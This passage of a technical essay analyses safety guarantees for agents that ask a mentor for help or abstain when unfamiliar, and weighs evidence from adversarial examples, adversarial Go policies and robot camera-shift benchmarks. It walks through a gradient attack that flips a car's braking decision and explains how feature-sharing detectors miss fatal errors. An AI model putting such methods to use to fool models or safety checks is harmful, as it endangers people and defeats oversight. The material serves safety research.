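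The network may well have proposed braking at 0.50 and changed its proposal within a distance of 0.01. That makes no difference, because the rule compares the network's proposals only with what the mentor did, not with each other.

The agent acts on a wrong proposal only if the mentor took the same action within 0.05 of the current state. Suppose the mentor accelerates at 0.70 and above, and has done so at 0.72. If the network proposes to accelerate at 0.68, the agent does so, and local generalization limits the added risk to 0.04L. The agent can therefore make such mistakes only near states where the mentor's own action changes, and there the assumption keeps the added risk small.

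All of this depends on the agent measuring the distance of 0.39 correctly. A car with a camera receives an image rather than the number 0.51, and the network's inner layers turn that image into features, a list of numbers that summarizes it. Suppose the agent measures distance between features, and the features at 0.51 are almost identical to those at 0.90. The computed distance is then below 0.05, so the agent accelerates and crashes, even though the proposal, the mentor's record and the hazard function haven't changed.

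A network can thus undermine the guarantee by making too many wrong proposals, distorting distances, or taking the mentor's place.

### The network as proposer

As a proposer, the network affects the guarantee through R alone. Plaut and colleagues derive R for a weighted vote over a list of candidate policies. Neither of their papers gives such a bound for a network trained by gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its error.

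The candidate policies could in principle be all networks of a given size. The VC dimension d of this set is finite for common network types, but it grows with the number of weights. If d = 1 million, L = 1 and the state space is one-dimensional, the bound on total regret falls below 1 only after about 10³¹ steps, ignoring constants and the 1/σ term.

The network's disagreements with the mentor have to become rarer over time. Suppose instead that a trained network keeps disagreeing once in a thousand steps. Over a million steps, R is 1,000. In one dimension the recommended threshold is ε = 0.001, so for L = 1 the bound LεR is 1, which allows catastrophe to be certain. A smaller threshold would help for this horizon. But R now grows in proportion to T, so the total regret is sure to vanish only if ε shrinks faster than 1/T, and the packing argument's limit on queries then exceeds the number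 of steps.

A rough policy can still do harm here because it may disagree with the mentor more often. If an attacker can find an input that fools the network at every step, every step is a mistake. Each mistake still adds at most Lε to the risk, but at L = 1 and ε = 0.001, a thousand mistakes raise the bound to 1, which makes it useless.

### The network as the measure of distance

Let φ be the function that turns a state into features, and suppose there are positive constants c and C such that, for all states s and s',

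c‖s − s'‖ ≤ ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖ ≤ C‖s − s'‖.

If the agent applies the threshold ε to distances between features, a proposal can pass only if the true distance is at most ε/c. A mistake then increases the risk of catastrophe by at most Lε/c instead of Lε.

The Lipschitz constant of the features, C, affects the number of queries. Two states whose features are more than ε apart may themselves be only ε/C apart, so the packing limit on queries can rise by a factor of Cⁿ. With C = 10 and three dimensions, the limit is a thousand times higher. Features that exaggerate small differences can therefore require more supervision, but they don't reduce safety as features that erase large differences do.

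Making a network smoother lowers C but does not raise c. In the extreme case, a network that gives every state the same features has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the lowest possible, but the agent would treat every state as familiar. Once the mentor had accelerated in one state, the agent would accept a proposal to accelerate in any state.

Both faults can occur together. In the braking example, the features for 0.51 may be far from those for 0.50 but close to those for 0.90, which makes C large and c close to zero.

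### The network as mentor

Liaw and Plaut expect that human supervision of every system may become impractical as the number of deployed AI systems grows. Another network, perhaps a larger one, could answer the agent's questions instead. But local generalization also depends on the mentor's actions, and a single lapse by the mentor can violate it even if the risk of each action is the same in every state. For example, if action a is always safe, action b is always fatal, and the mentor chooses a in every state except s*, where it chooses b, then no finite L satisfies the condition.

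If states come from a continuous distribution, the agent will almost surely never land exactly on s*, so the violation has no practical effect. The violation matters if an adversary chooses the states, or if the mentor errs throughout a small region. With such a region, the inequality fails in the same way at its edge.

The harm comes when the agent copies the mentor's error in s* to nearby states. Suppose b is fatal only half the time, and the agent asks the mentor in s*, takes b, survives and records the pair (s*, b). Whenever Γ later proposes b within ε of s*, the proposal passes, although the mentor would choose a there. Each such step adds 0.5 to the regret, however small ε is. The mentor's error in s* adds no regret, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor.

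A human mentor with momentary lapses would cause the same problem. Adversarial examples make the problem more worrying for networks, because an attacker may be able to find a state like s* on purpose.

### A bound for an imperfect detector

The bound LεR requires exact distances. Plaut and colleagues don't give a version for a detector that sometimes errs, but a small change to their proof gives one. Every step falls into one of four cases.

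1. Γ proposes the mentor's action. The agent takes that action whether or not it asks, so it loses nothing.
2. Γ makes a mistake and the agent asks for help. Again it loses nothing.
3. Γ makes a mistake, the detector lets it pass, and the mentor did take the proposed action in a state within ε. The agent loses at most Lε.
4. Γ makes a mistake and the detector lets it pass, although the mentor took the proposed action in no state within ε. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 1.

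Let m be the expected number of steps in the fourth case. Then

additive regret ≤ LεR + m.

R stays the same because the proof of the limit on the number of mistakes doesn't use distances. The limit holds for every permitted way of generating states, including states the agent reaches because of the detector's errors.

With L = 1, R = 20 and ε = 0.001, the term LεR is 0.02. If the detector misses 5% of the mistakes, m is 1 and the bound is 1.02. This bound rules nothing out, because two probabilities of avoiding catastrophe can't differ by more than 1. To keep m at 0.02 as well, the detector can miss only one mistake in a thousand.

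This rate concerns mistakes, not all inputs. In a run of a million steps with 20 mistakes, a detector that misjudges a single state is right 99.9999% of the time. If that state is a far-off mistake, the agent may still cause a catastrophe. So high average accuracy is weak evidence that m is small.

Longer runs also need better detectors. In the journal paper, R grows with T, so if the detector wrongly passes a fixed share of mistakes, m grows too. For the total regret to go to zero, that share has to shrink faster than R grows.

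The bound is pessimistic because it treats every far-off mistake as catastrophic. If such a mistake causes a catastrophe only once in a hundred times, m = 1 adds 0.01 to the regret. But relying on that lower figure requires knowledge of the hazard function that local generalization doesn't provide.

### Detectors that share the network's features

The detector is most likely to miss mistakes if it relies on the same features as the network that makes them. Qian (2026) proved in *Removable Defects* that if a collection of safe cases and a collection of fatal cases have the same distribution of features, a detector that receives only those features must let the agent act in the same share of both. This is because the detector's decision is a function of the features, so equal distributions of features lead to equal distributions of decisions.

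If the two distributions differ, the share of cases in which the detector lets the agent act differs between them by at most their total variation distance. For example, if this distance is 0.05 and the detector lets the agent act in 95% of the safe cases, it also lets the agent act in at least 90% of the fatal ones.

Qian also calculates when such a detector becomes useless. Suppose acting in a safe case scores 1, asking for help scores −1, and up to 0.1% of the indistinguishable cases may be fatal. Once a fatal error scores below −1,999, the strategy with the best worst case is to ask every time. Choosing the detector after seeing the deployment data doesn't help, because that data can show how many cases are fatal but not which ones.

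*Removable Defects* is a single-author preprint with no experiments, but both proofs are elementary and hold under their assumptions. Those assumptions are strict, and the features of two different images rarely coincide exactly. If the features at 0.51 and 0.90 differ by a millionth, some detector could in principle tell the two states apart, and the lemma doesn't rule that out. The ask-for-help rule with ε = 0.05 would still confuse them. Qian treats this as a separate kind of defect, in which the features still contain the information needed to distinguish the states but the available detectors can't use it. Data from deployment can then help in choosing a better detector.

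Qian also acknowledges experiments by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) in which a detector sharing the network's representation could beat an independent one. They measured average performance on ordinary inputs, whereas the lemma concerns the worst case. Shared features may therefore work well for catching common errors but poorly for catching a rare fatal error that the features hide.

### Committing or abstaining without a mentor

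Liaw and Plaut study a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which the agent sees an input, chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. The agent's choices don't influence later inputs. The inputs are points in n-dimensional space, drawn independently from one unknown distribution.

The agent can either abstain, which always yields a reward of 0, or commit, which means running a policy it learned beforehand. The reward r(x) from committing on input x is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, so a single error can outweigh any number of successes. The origin represents a fully familiar input, where committing is worthwhile (r(0) > 0). The distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Regret compares the agent with one that always takes the better action.

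| | Mentor guarantee | Commit-or-abstain guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do when unsure | Ask the mentor | Abstain |
| What it learns from | The mentor's actions | A noisy reward after each commitment |
| What must vary gradually | The effect of using the mentor's action for a nearby state | The reward from running the fixed policy |
| What goes to zero as T grows | Total regret | Average regret per step |
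| Does the algorithm need to know L? | No | Yes |

The smoothness assumption is |r(x) − r(x')| ≤ L‖x − x'‖. Here r is the reward from letting the policy act unchecked, so it corresponds to the policy hazard, and the bound A + BK applies, where K is the network's own Lipschitz constant.

Suppose the network from the braking example brakes at 0.50, for a reward of 1, but accelerates at 0.51 and causes a crash, for a reward of −1,000. The reward falls by 1,001 over a distance of 0.01, so L is at least 100,100. Under the mentor guarantee, the same switch led to only one question. If the network picks from a finite set of actions, the reward may jump at the switch, and then no finite L exists. Liaw and Plaut leave rewards that are only piecewise smooth to future work.

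Using the network's features as the input doesn't solve this, even if the network's choice varies gradually with those features. If 0.51 and 0.90 have the same features, the distance between them is zero, but accelerating still earns −1,000 at 0.51 and 1 at 0.90, so again no finite L works.

Abstaining also has to be safe, and sometimes it isn't. For example, it isn't safe for a car to stop in the fast lane of a motorway or for an anaesthesia machine to switch off during an operation.

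Liaw and Plaut point out that earlier guarantees for agents with a safe fallback generally assume instead that one step can do only limited harm and that the fallback meets the safety constraints by a known margin. The agent can then explore aggressively with a known probability. These assumptions avoid the question of smoothness, but a limit on the harm from one step is hard to justify when a single error may be irreparable.

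### When caution is necessary and when it fails

Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. Liaw and Plaut prove that committing at the first step can lead to infinite expected regret. Their assumptions allow the reward function r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. With this function, the expected loss from the first commitment is at least L times the inputs' average distance from the origin, minus 1. If that average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret of every algorithm that always commits at the first step.

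The same argument works for an algorithm that commits at the first step with some fixed probability or abstains for a fixed number of steps before exploring. The algorithm has to take into account how unfamiliar the input is.

An infinite average distance requires a distribution with very heavy tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. For normally distributed inputs, the average distance and the expected loss are both finite, but the expected loss is still proportional to L. With L = 100,100 and an average distance of 1, the expected loss from the first commitment would be about 100,000.

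Another theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and the reward function is either 1 everywhere, in which case the policy works perfectly on unfamiliar inputs, or 1 − L‖x‖, in which case it fails badly on them. Both functions equal 1 at the origin, so the agent can't tell which one it faces from good performance on familiar inputs.

With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that never commits gives up 1,000 if the policy works, and an agent that commits even once loses 999 if it doesn't. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, so it has to decide whether to commit for the first time without any information. If both reward functions are equally likely, its expected regret is at least 499.5, or about half a unit per step. Since this per-step regret doesn't shrink as T grows, no algorithm can guarantee that it goes to zero. In this example,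 a mentor could resolve the uncertainty by showing the agent once whether to commit.

### The trusted region

The algorithm that Liaw and Plaut propose for less extreme inputs works as follows.

1. Divide the input space into cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)), and trust every cube that touches the ball of radius ln T around the origin.
2. If an input falls outside the trusted cubes, abstain.
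3. If it falls inside one, take the average reward from earlier commitments in that cube. Add a margin for noise, which shrinks as the commitments accumulate, and a margin of L√n·w for how much the reward can vary within the cube.
4. If the sum is below zero, abstain in this cube from now on. Otherwise commit, and update the average.

Inside the trusted region, the agent commits in every cube that it hasn't yet shown to be harmful, including cubes it has never tried. Its safety comes from the radius, because by the Lipschitz assumption the loss from a commitment inside the region can't be much more than L ln T.

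For T = 1 million, the radius of the trusted region is about 13.8. Suppose inputs are one-dimensional, the reward is 1 − |x|, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At x = 11 the agent will run the policy, with an expected reward of −10 each time, and may do so up to about five times before it rules out that cube. The harmful part of the trusted region contains about 2,600 cubes, and the algorithm learns about each one separately. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the algorithm wastes information by ignoring data from neighbouring cubes.

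They describe such errors as bad but not catastrophic. In the journal paper, Plaut and colleagues had already suggested that an agent might learn from such errors, as someone who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. This works only if damage grows gradually with unfamiliarity, so that the agent encounters moderate harm before irreparable harm. For the network with L = 100,100, the same radius permits a loss of about 1.4 million from one commitment.

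The Lipschitz assumption also ensures that a cube's average reward is close to the reward on every input in the cube. Suppose the network earns 1 on 99% of the inputs in a cube and loses 50 on the other 1%, where it abruptly chooses a different action. The average reward is 0.49, so the agent keeps committing there and keeps losing 50 on that 1%. A small Lipschitz constant rules out this case because rewards within a small cube are then nearly equal.

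The algorithm needs a value for L to set its margin, so an engineer would have to know, before deploying the network, how abruptly the reward from running it can change. The algorithm also relies on the distance from the origin. If the network's features make a very unfamiliar input look familiar, the agent commits, and there is no limit to how much it can lose.

Even when all the assumptions hold, errors in this model are irreparable only relative to the time horizon. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but hardly matters over a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest that future models might include states the agent can never escape.

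### The cost of many dimensions

Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret of their algorithm is on the order of

(L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where v measures the variance of the noise. The last term counts the inputs that fall outside the ball of radius ln T, each of which forfeits a reward of at most 1. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the share outside the ball goes to zero as T grows. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero as well.

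It may do so extremely slowly. If we look only at the power of T, halving the average regret takes 2^(n+2) times as many steps. That is a factor of 8 in one dimension, 4,096 in ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ in a hundred.

The logarithms weaken the bound further. An agent that always abstains has an average regret of at most 1, because no reward exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 1 per step. Ignoring constants, the factor L + v and inputs outside the ball, this happens after about 24 million steps in one dimension and about 10³⁹⁰ steps in ten. If L is 100,100, the one-dimensional figure rises to about 4 × 10²⁵.

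These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithm can do much better on easy problems. Liaw and Plaut simulated it on one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 steps, with ten runs per setting. With Cauchy inputs and the reward 1 − |x|, a standard bandit algorithm had enormous regret, while their algorithm learned where to commit. At 500,000 steps, about 5% of Cauchy inputs lie outside the ball. With normally distributed inputs, the standard algorithm also did well because very unfamiliar inputs were very rare. The simulations included no neural network, and the steepest reward function had a Lipschitz constant of 1.

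A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so neither guarantee is practical if the agent measures distances between raw images. Liaw and Plaut suggest that better rates may be possible if the inputs vary in only a few dimensions. An agent could exploit this by measuring distances between the network's features instead, but it would then depend on the network to keep the features of dangerous states apart from those of safe ones.

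## Adversarial examples and ordinary small changes as evidence about learned policies

If a small change in the input can make a network choose a dangerous action, the reward from running the network may change too steeply for the commit-or-abstain guarantee to hold, and an ask-for-help agent may make more mistakes than its bound allows. Researchers have studied such changes since 2013, at first by searching for the worst ones. More recent experiments test ordinary changes instead, such as moving a robot's camera or rewording its instructions.

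### How a gradient finds an adversarial example

Engineers train a network by computing a gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with each of its weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. For an image, this gives the rate at which the error changes with each pixel value. The attacker moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the error.

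Suppose a car uses a linear model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The car brakes if the score is above zero and accelerates otherwise. The image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so there are 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an image of a pedestrian has a score of 3.

1. The gradient of the score is simply the list of weights.
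2. The attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount.
3. Each of these changes lowers the score by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004.
4. Together, the 150,528 changes lower it by about 5.9.

The score is now −2.9, so the car accelerates, although the two images look the same to a person. If the attacker had picked the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.015.

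*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to many small input changes adding up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε can move the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even if the change to each one stays the same size. The paper's simplest demonstration used a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the altered ones. Each pixel value could change by 0.25, which is a large change, but people can still read the digits because the images are almost purely black and white.

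The car's action can change abruptly even though its score is linear and so has no kinks or jumps. The score's steepness depends on how we measure distance. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1,505 if distance is the largest change in any one pixel value, and about 3.9 if it is straight-line distance. The attack is tiny by the first measure (0.004) and much larger by the second (1.5).

A neural network's gradient differs from one input to the next, so the calculation is only approximate. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it works anyway because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. On handwritten digits, one step along the signs of the gradient made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

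The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. In the digit experiment, this reduced the error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or more, since random noise rarely changes an image in a direction that causes mistakes.

### From image classifiers to game-playing policies

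In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In some sets of photographs, the altered images looked the same to a person as the originals. An image altered to fool one network often also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an adversarial example using a similar network, without access to the target network.

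*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested networks that choose actions rather than only output labels. The networks played four Atari games from screen images and were trained with three learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). All were vulnerable to adversarial attacks, though those trained with TRPO and A3C seemed more resistant. Learning by trial and error had not removed the weakness, even though such an agent collects its own training examples and might have come across its errors during training.

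### How robust the best image classifiers are

Researchers have measured robustness most thoroughly on image classifiers. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack of a given size. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 entries on this leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The most robust entries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both date from 2024.

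| Dataset | Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker can change the classifier's answer from right to wrong on about 18 in every 100 images. Some of these changes may be justified, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label. But a tenth is less than 18 in 100, and even the dataset's closest photographs with different labels are much further apart than the attack can move an image.

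The robust classifiers are also less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary ones, by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. A robust network is therefore a poor choice for an ask-for-help agent if nobody attacks it, since lower accuracy means more mistakes.

Without adversarial training or another defence, a network's accuracy under attack is close to zero. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.5% to 0.2% under an attack of about 8/255. Their defence adds random noise to each image and then smooths it while preserving edges. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 74.32% accuracy against AutoAttack and 73.00% against a version of AutoAttack that accounts for the randomness. They suspect that part of the gain in some of their tests came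 from gradient masking, which makes the gradient less useful to the attacker without removing the network's errors.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained classifiers to imitate the internal features of an image generator. They reached 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet, which also did not beat the 2024 records. Bartoldson and colleagues had extrapolated from the relation between robustness and computing power to estimate that matching people's 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. The estimate suggests that larger networks and more data alone won't solve the problem soon, though a better method could make it obsolete.

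Robust accuracy does not measure smoothness. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which holds the record for robust accuracy, adds a filter before the activation functions of classifiers that others had already trained against attacks. The filter replaces an internal feature with its average value if the feature is close to that average, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This removes many small disturbances and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the feature jumps at the edge of the filtered range, so the network's scores may jump too and need not have a finite Lipschitz constant.

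The figures are also upper limits, because a stronger attack might find errors that AutoAttack missed. Only certified accuracy, which is established by proof, can rule that out.

### Why rare errors lie close by

A network may correctly classify nearly all randomly disturbed copies of an image and still misclassify an image very close to the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explained this with a simple geometric model in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

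Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n pixel values. Suppose also that the network is wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the original image, so that its errors fill a half-space.

Whether a noisy image crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise moves it in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This movement is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. If p is the probability of an error, then

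p = P(σZ > d) = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Z is again a standard normal variable and Φ its cumulative distribution function. For an error rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is about −3.1, so the nearest error is 3.1σ away.

The noise as a whole moves the image much further. Its expected squared length is nσ², so its typical length is σ√n, or about 388σ for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Yet it causes an error only once in a thousand times, while a change of 3.1σ in the right direction always causes one.

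Reducing the error rate moves the nearest error away only slowly:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | How many times further typical noise moves the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1σ | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ | 65 |

When the error rate under random noise falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the distance from an image to the nearest error less than doubles. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor way to show that an image has no errors close by.

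The errors of a real network don't fill an exact half-space, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. A network with adversarial training deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

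One example was a photograph of a panda. With noise of σ = 0.08, the classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy versions for a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024. The half-space model for one kind of error can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

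The estimated distance to the nearest error can also be too low. Suppose all errors lie outside a ball of radius about 390σ around the original image. Noise again causes an error about one time in a thousand, but the nearest error is about 390σ away instead of 3.1σ.

A weaker statement holds for errors of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if noise causes an error at least 0.1% of the time, at least half of the *noisy* images lie within 3.1σ of an error. In the example with the ball, a typical noisy image is about 2σ from the ball's surface. Since real cameras produce noisy images, this statement may be more relevant to an agent, but it doesn't measure how likely the agent is to move toward the error.

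### Strong Go programs and trained opponents

An opponent can lead an agent into an error without altering the agent's inputs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to play the board game Go against KataGo. The programs won more than 97% of their games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength.

These opponents won by leading KataGo into situations where it made serious blunders, not by playing well. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack and found that the underlying weakness persisted.

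This result is stronger evidence than an altered image in one respect, because every position arose through legal moves and KataGo's input represented the board accurately. KataGo played excellently on average but still failed in positions that a determined opponent could reach.

However, KataGo's losses to these opponents are weaker evidence that its policy changes abruptly between similar states. The opponents may have won by steering KataGo into positions unlike those it had learned from, rather than positions almost identical to ones it handled well. In Go, one stone can also decide whether a large group survives, so the risk of a given move can change sharply between boards that differ by a single stone. A blunder might therefore reflect an abrupt change in the policy, an abrupt change in the risk, or an unfamiliar position. Experiments that change how a task looks but keep the task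 the same can separate these explanations better.

### Robots with a moved camera

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a test of this kind for simulated robot arms. A neural network turns camera images and a written instruction into the arm's movements. The test takes the tasks of an older benchmark, LIBERO, and changes one of seven things: the camera's view, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the amount of sensor noise, or the arrangement of objects.

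*DIVA* (2026) reports that the test contains 10,030 variants, including 1,599 that change the camera and 1,550 that change the starting pose. Under the official rules, engineers train the network only on demonstrations of the standard tasks, and it attempts each variant once. Nobody searches for the change that would do the most damage, so the results are informative about deployment without an adversary.

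Success under a changed camera varies widely between policies:

| Policy | Standard tasks | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| *ΔWAM* (2026) | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) | 88.6% | 9.8% |
| *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), trained on the standard view | 91.1% | 16.8% |
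| The same work's method, trained on many views | 94.2% | 87.2% |

The *ΔWAM* policy had the best overall result on the changed tasks in its comparison, but it still failed on 12.2% of them, up from 1.8% on the standard tasks. When the camera moved, it failed on 39.1%.

A policy's robustness to one ordinary change is a poor guide to its robustness to another. *ΔWAM* succeeded on 96.2% of tasks with a changed starting pose, but did much worse with a changed camera. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded on only 66.0% of tasks with a changed starting pose, but on 69.7% of those with a changed camera, which was better than *ΔWAM*.

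The most encouraging result is in the last row of the table, where the engineers trained the network to produce consistent actions for pairs of images showing the same scene from different cameras. Success under changed cameras rose from 16.8% to 87.2%, without any loss on the standard tasks. Training on the pairs without the consistency requirement gave 79.8%, so most of the gain came from the additional views. Neural networks therefore don't have to be this fragile. But the remedy worked because the engineers knew that the camera might move and could generate the missing images, which isn't possible for a change nobody has foreseen.

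Whether moving the camera counts as a *small* change depends on the measure of distance. It changes most of the pixels, often by a lot, so these results don't imply a large Lipschitz constant with respect to pixels. But if the state consists of the positions of the arm and the objects, moving the camera doesn't change it. The same arm movement would still complete the task, yet the network outputs a different one, so its output isn't even a function of this physical state.

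A failed task in a simulator is also not a catastrophe, and most of these failures would presumably be harmless in a real kitchen, where the robot could try again. The success rates measure how often the network acts wrongly after an ordinary change, but not how dangerous those wrong actions are.

### Reworded instructions

Harmlessly rewording an instruction doesn't change the physical situation, the task or the right action. On the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, the *ΔWAM* policy succeeded 91.2% of the time, seven points below its result on the standard tasks. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* succeeded 80.1% of the time on the reworded instructions.

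*ReliabilityBench* (2026) proposes a similar test for agents built on language models, which carry out tasks by writing text and calling software tools. The test measures whether an agent still succeeds when users paraphrase a request, list their conditions in a different order, add irrelevant details or correct themselves halfway through. The paper measures this separately from consistency, which is whether the agent succeeds every time on exactly the same input.

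Separating the effect of a rewording from chance matters because many language-model agents choose partly at random. Suppose an agent completes a task on 80% of attempts, whatever the wording. Two attempts will then have different outcomes 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if the instruction is identical. An experimenter who tries each of two wordings once might attribute these differences to the rewording. To avoid this, the experimenter has to repeat each wording many times and compare the success rates.

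Success rates can also hide differences in behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures how much an agent's actions and their order vary between runs, as well as whether it succeeds. The actions often matter more than whether the agent completes the task when the goal is to avoid catastrophe. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space can complete the task by deleting old log files or by deleting the only backup.

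These definitions specify what to measure, but they don't establish how often a harmless rewording makes a language-model agent do something irreparable. The robot results show that rewording can change what a network does, but agents that work in text may fail at different rates.

### What the failures imply about the world's hazard

Adversarial examples show that a learned policy, and with it the policy hazard, can change abruptly, but not that the hazard function can. In the car example, the attacker changed the image but not the road, so accelerating was as dangerous as before.

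When researchers count a changed classification in an adversarial example as an error, they assume that the original label is still correct for the altered image. If the correct label had changed too, the new classification might be right. So a list of adversarial examples can't be evidence that small changes to an image change its correct label, because the researchers assumed in each case that the label stayed the same.

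Adversarial examples also don't refute local generalization for an agent with a human mentor. A change people can't see will rarely alter the mentor's action, so the inequality holds trivially. The same is true of a moved camera or a harmless rewording.

These failures are a more direct problem for the commit-or-abstain guarantee. With the same rewards as in the earlier braking example, if an attack changes each pixel value by 1/255, the Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 255,255 when distance is measured by the largest change in any pixel value.

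### How often an agent would encounter such inputs

A natural reply is that adversarial examples almost never occur unless somebody looks for them. The effect of random noise supports this, and so does an experiment in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022). Kindermans and Staats used an artificial image problem with a known true boundary between the classes, and trained networks on enough data to approximate an unlimited supply.

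The networks' ordinary errors were mostly close to the true boundary, on images that people also found difficult. But adversarial examples existed almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only altered images that could have occurred in the original problem, about 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and most of the rest were close to the true boundary.

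This is reassuring for an agent that encounters only inputs like those it was trained on. If hazards are smooth, a wrong switch near a tie between two actions adds little risk. Switches far from any tie are the dangerous ones, and in this experiment nearly all of them required images that would never occur naturally.

But the moved cameras show that natural inputs can fall outside the kind a policy was trained on. No attacker has to construct an image from a new angle, yet such images are outside the range of the standard demonstrations. When given them, the robot policies described above failed on between 30% and 90% of tasks, except for the policies trained on many views. The artificial problem of Kindermans and Staats had a fixed set of possible images, whereas a deployed robot's surroundings change in ways that its training data don't cover.

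The reply is also weaker for agents that have opponents. A robot that sorts laundry probably has none, but a program that trades or negotiates does. The Go experts could exploit a weakness without a computer once they had learned it. For an agent with opponents, the share of bad states among random ones is weak evidence of how often the agent will be in a bad state.

Under ordinary changes, the ask-for-help rule would require more help or be less safe. If each failed task counts as one mistake, the *ΔWAM* policy makes about 22 times as many mistakes when the camera is moved (39.1% instead of 1.8%). To keep the bound LεR the same, the familiarity threshold ε would have to be about 22 times smaller, and the agent would ask for help more often.

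Even then, the rule protects the robot only if it measures distance well. Suppose a cup stands on the left and the new view misleads the robot into proposing to reach right. If distance depends on the objects' true positions, the robot asks because the mentor has never reached right in a similar state. If distance depends on raw pixels, the robot asks because every image from the new angle is far from the record, so it would also ask if it had correctly proposed to reach left.

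Comparing states by the distance between the network's own features is dangerous. According to *LIBERO-Plus*, moving the camera typically makes policies misjudge where things are. From the new angle, a cup on the left may produce features similar to those of a cup on the right seen from the old angle. Because the mentor reached right in that earlier state, the check would then accept the wrong proposal to reach right.

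## Measured Lipschitz constants of neural networks

Adversarial examples and moved cameras show that a network's output can change sharply at particular inputs. The network's Lipschitz constant K limits how sharply the output can change anywhere and, through the bound A + BK, how steeply the policy hazard can rise. For large networks, the estimated upper and lower bounds on K are far apart. For one standard image classifier, they differ by a factor of about 10⁴⁰.

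### Global and local constants

The global constant covers all possible inputs, including random static that no camera would record. A local constant covers only some region, such as a small ball around one photograph.

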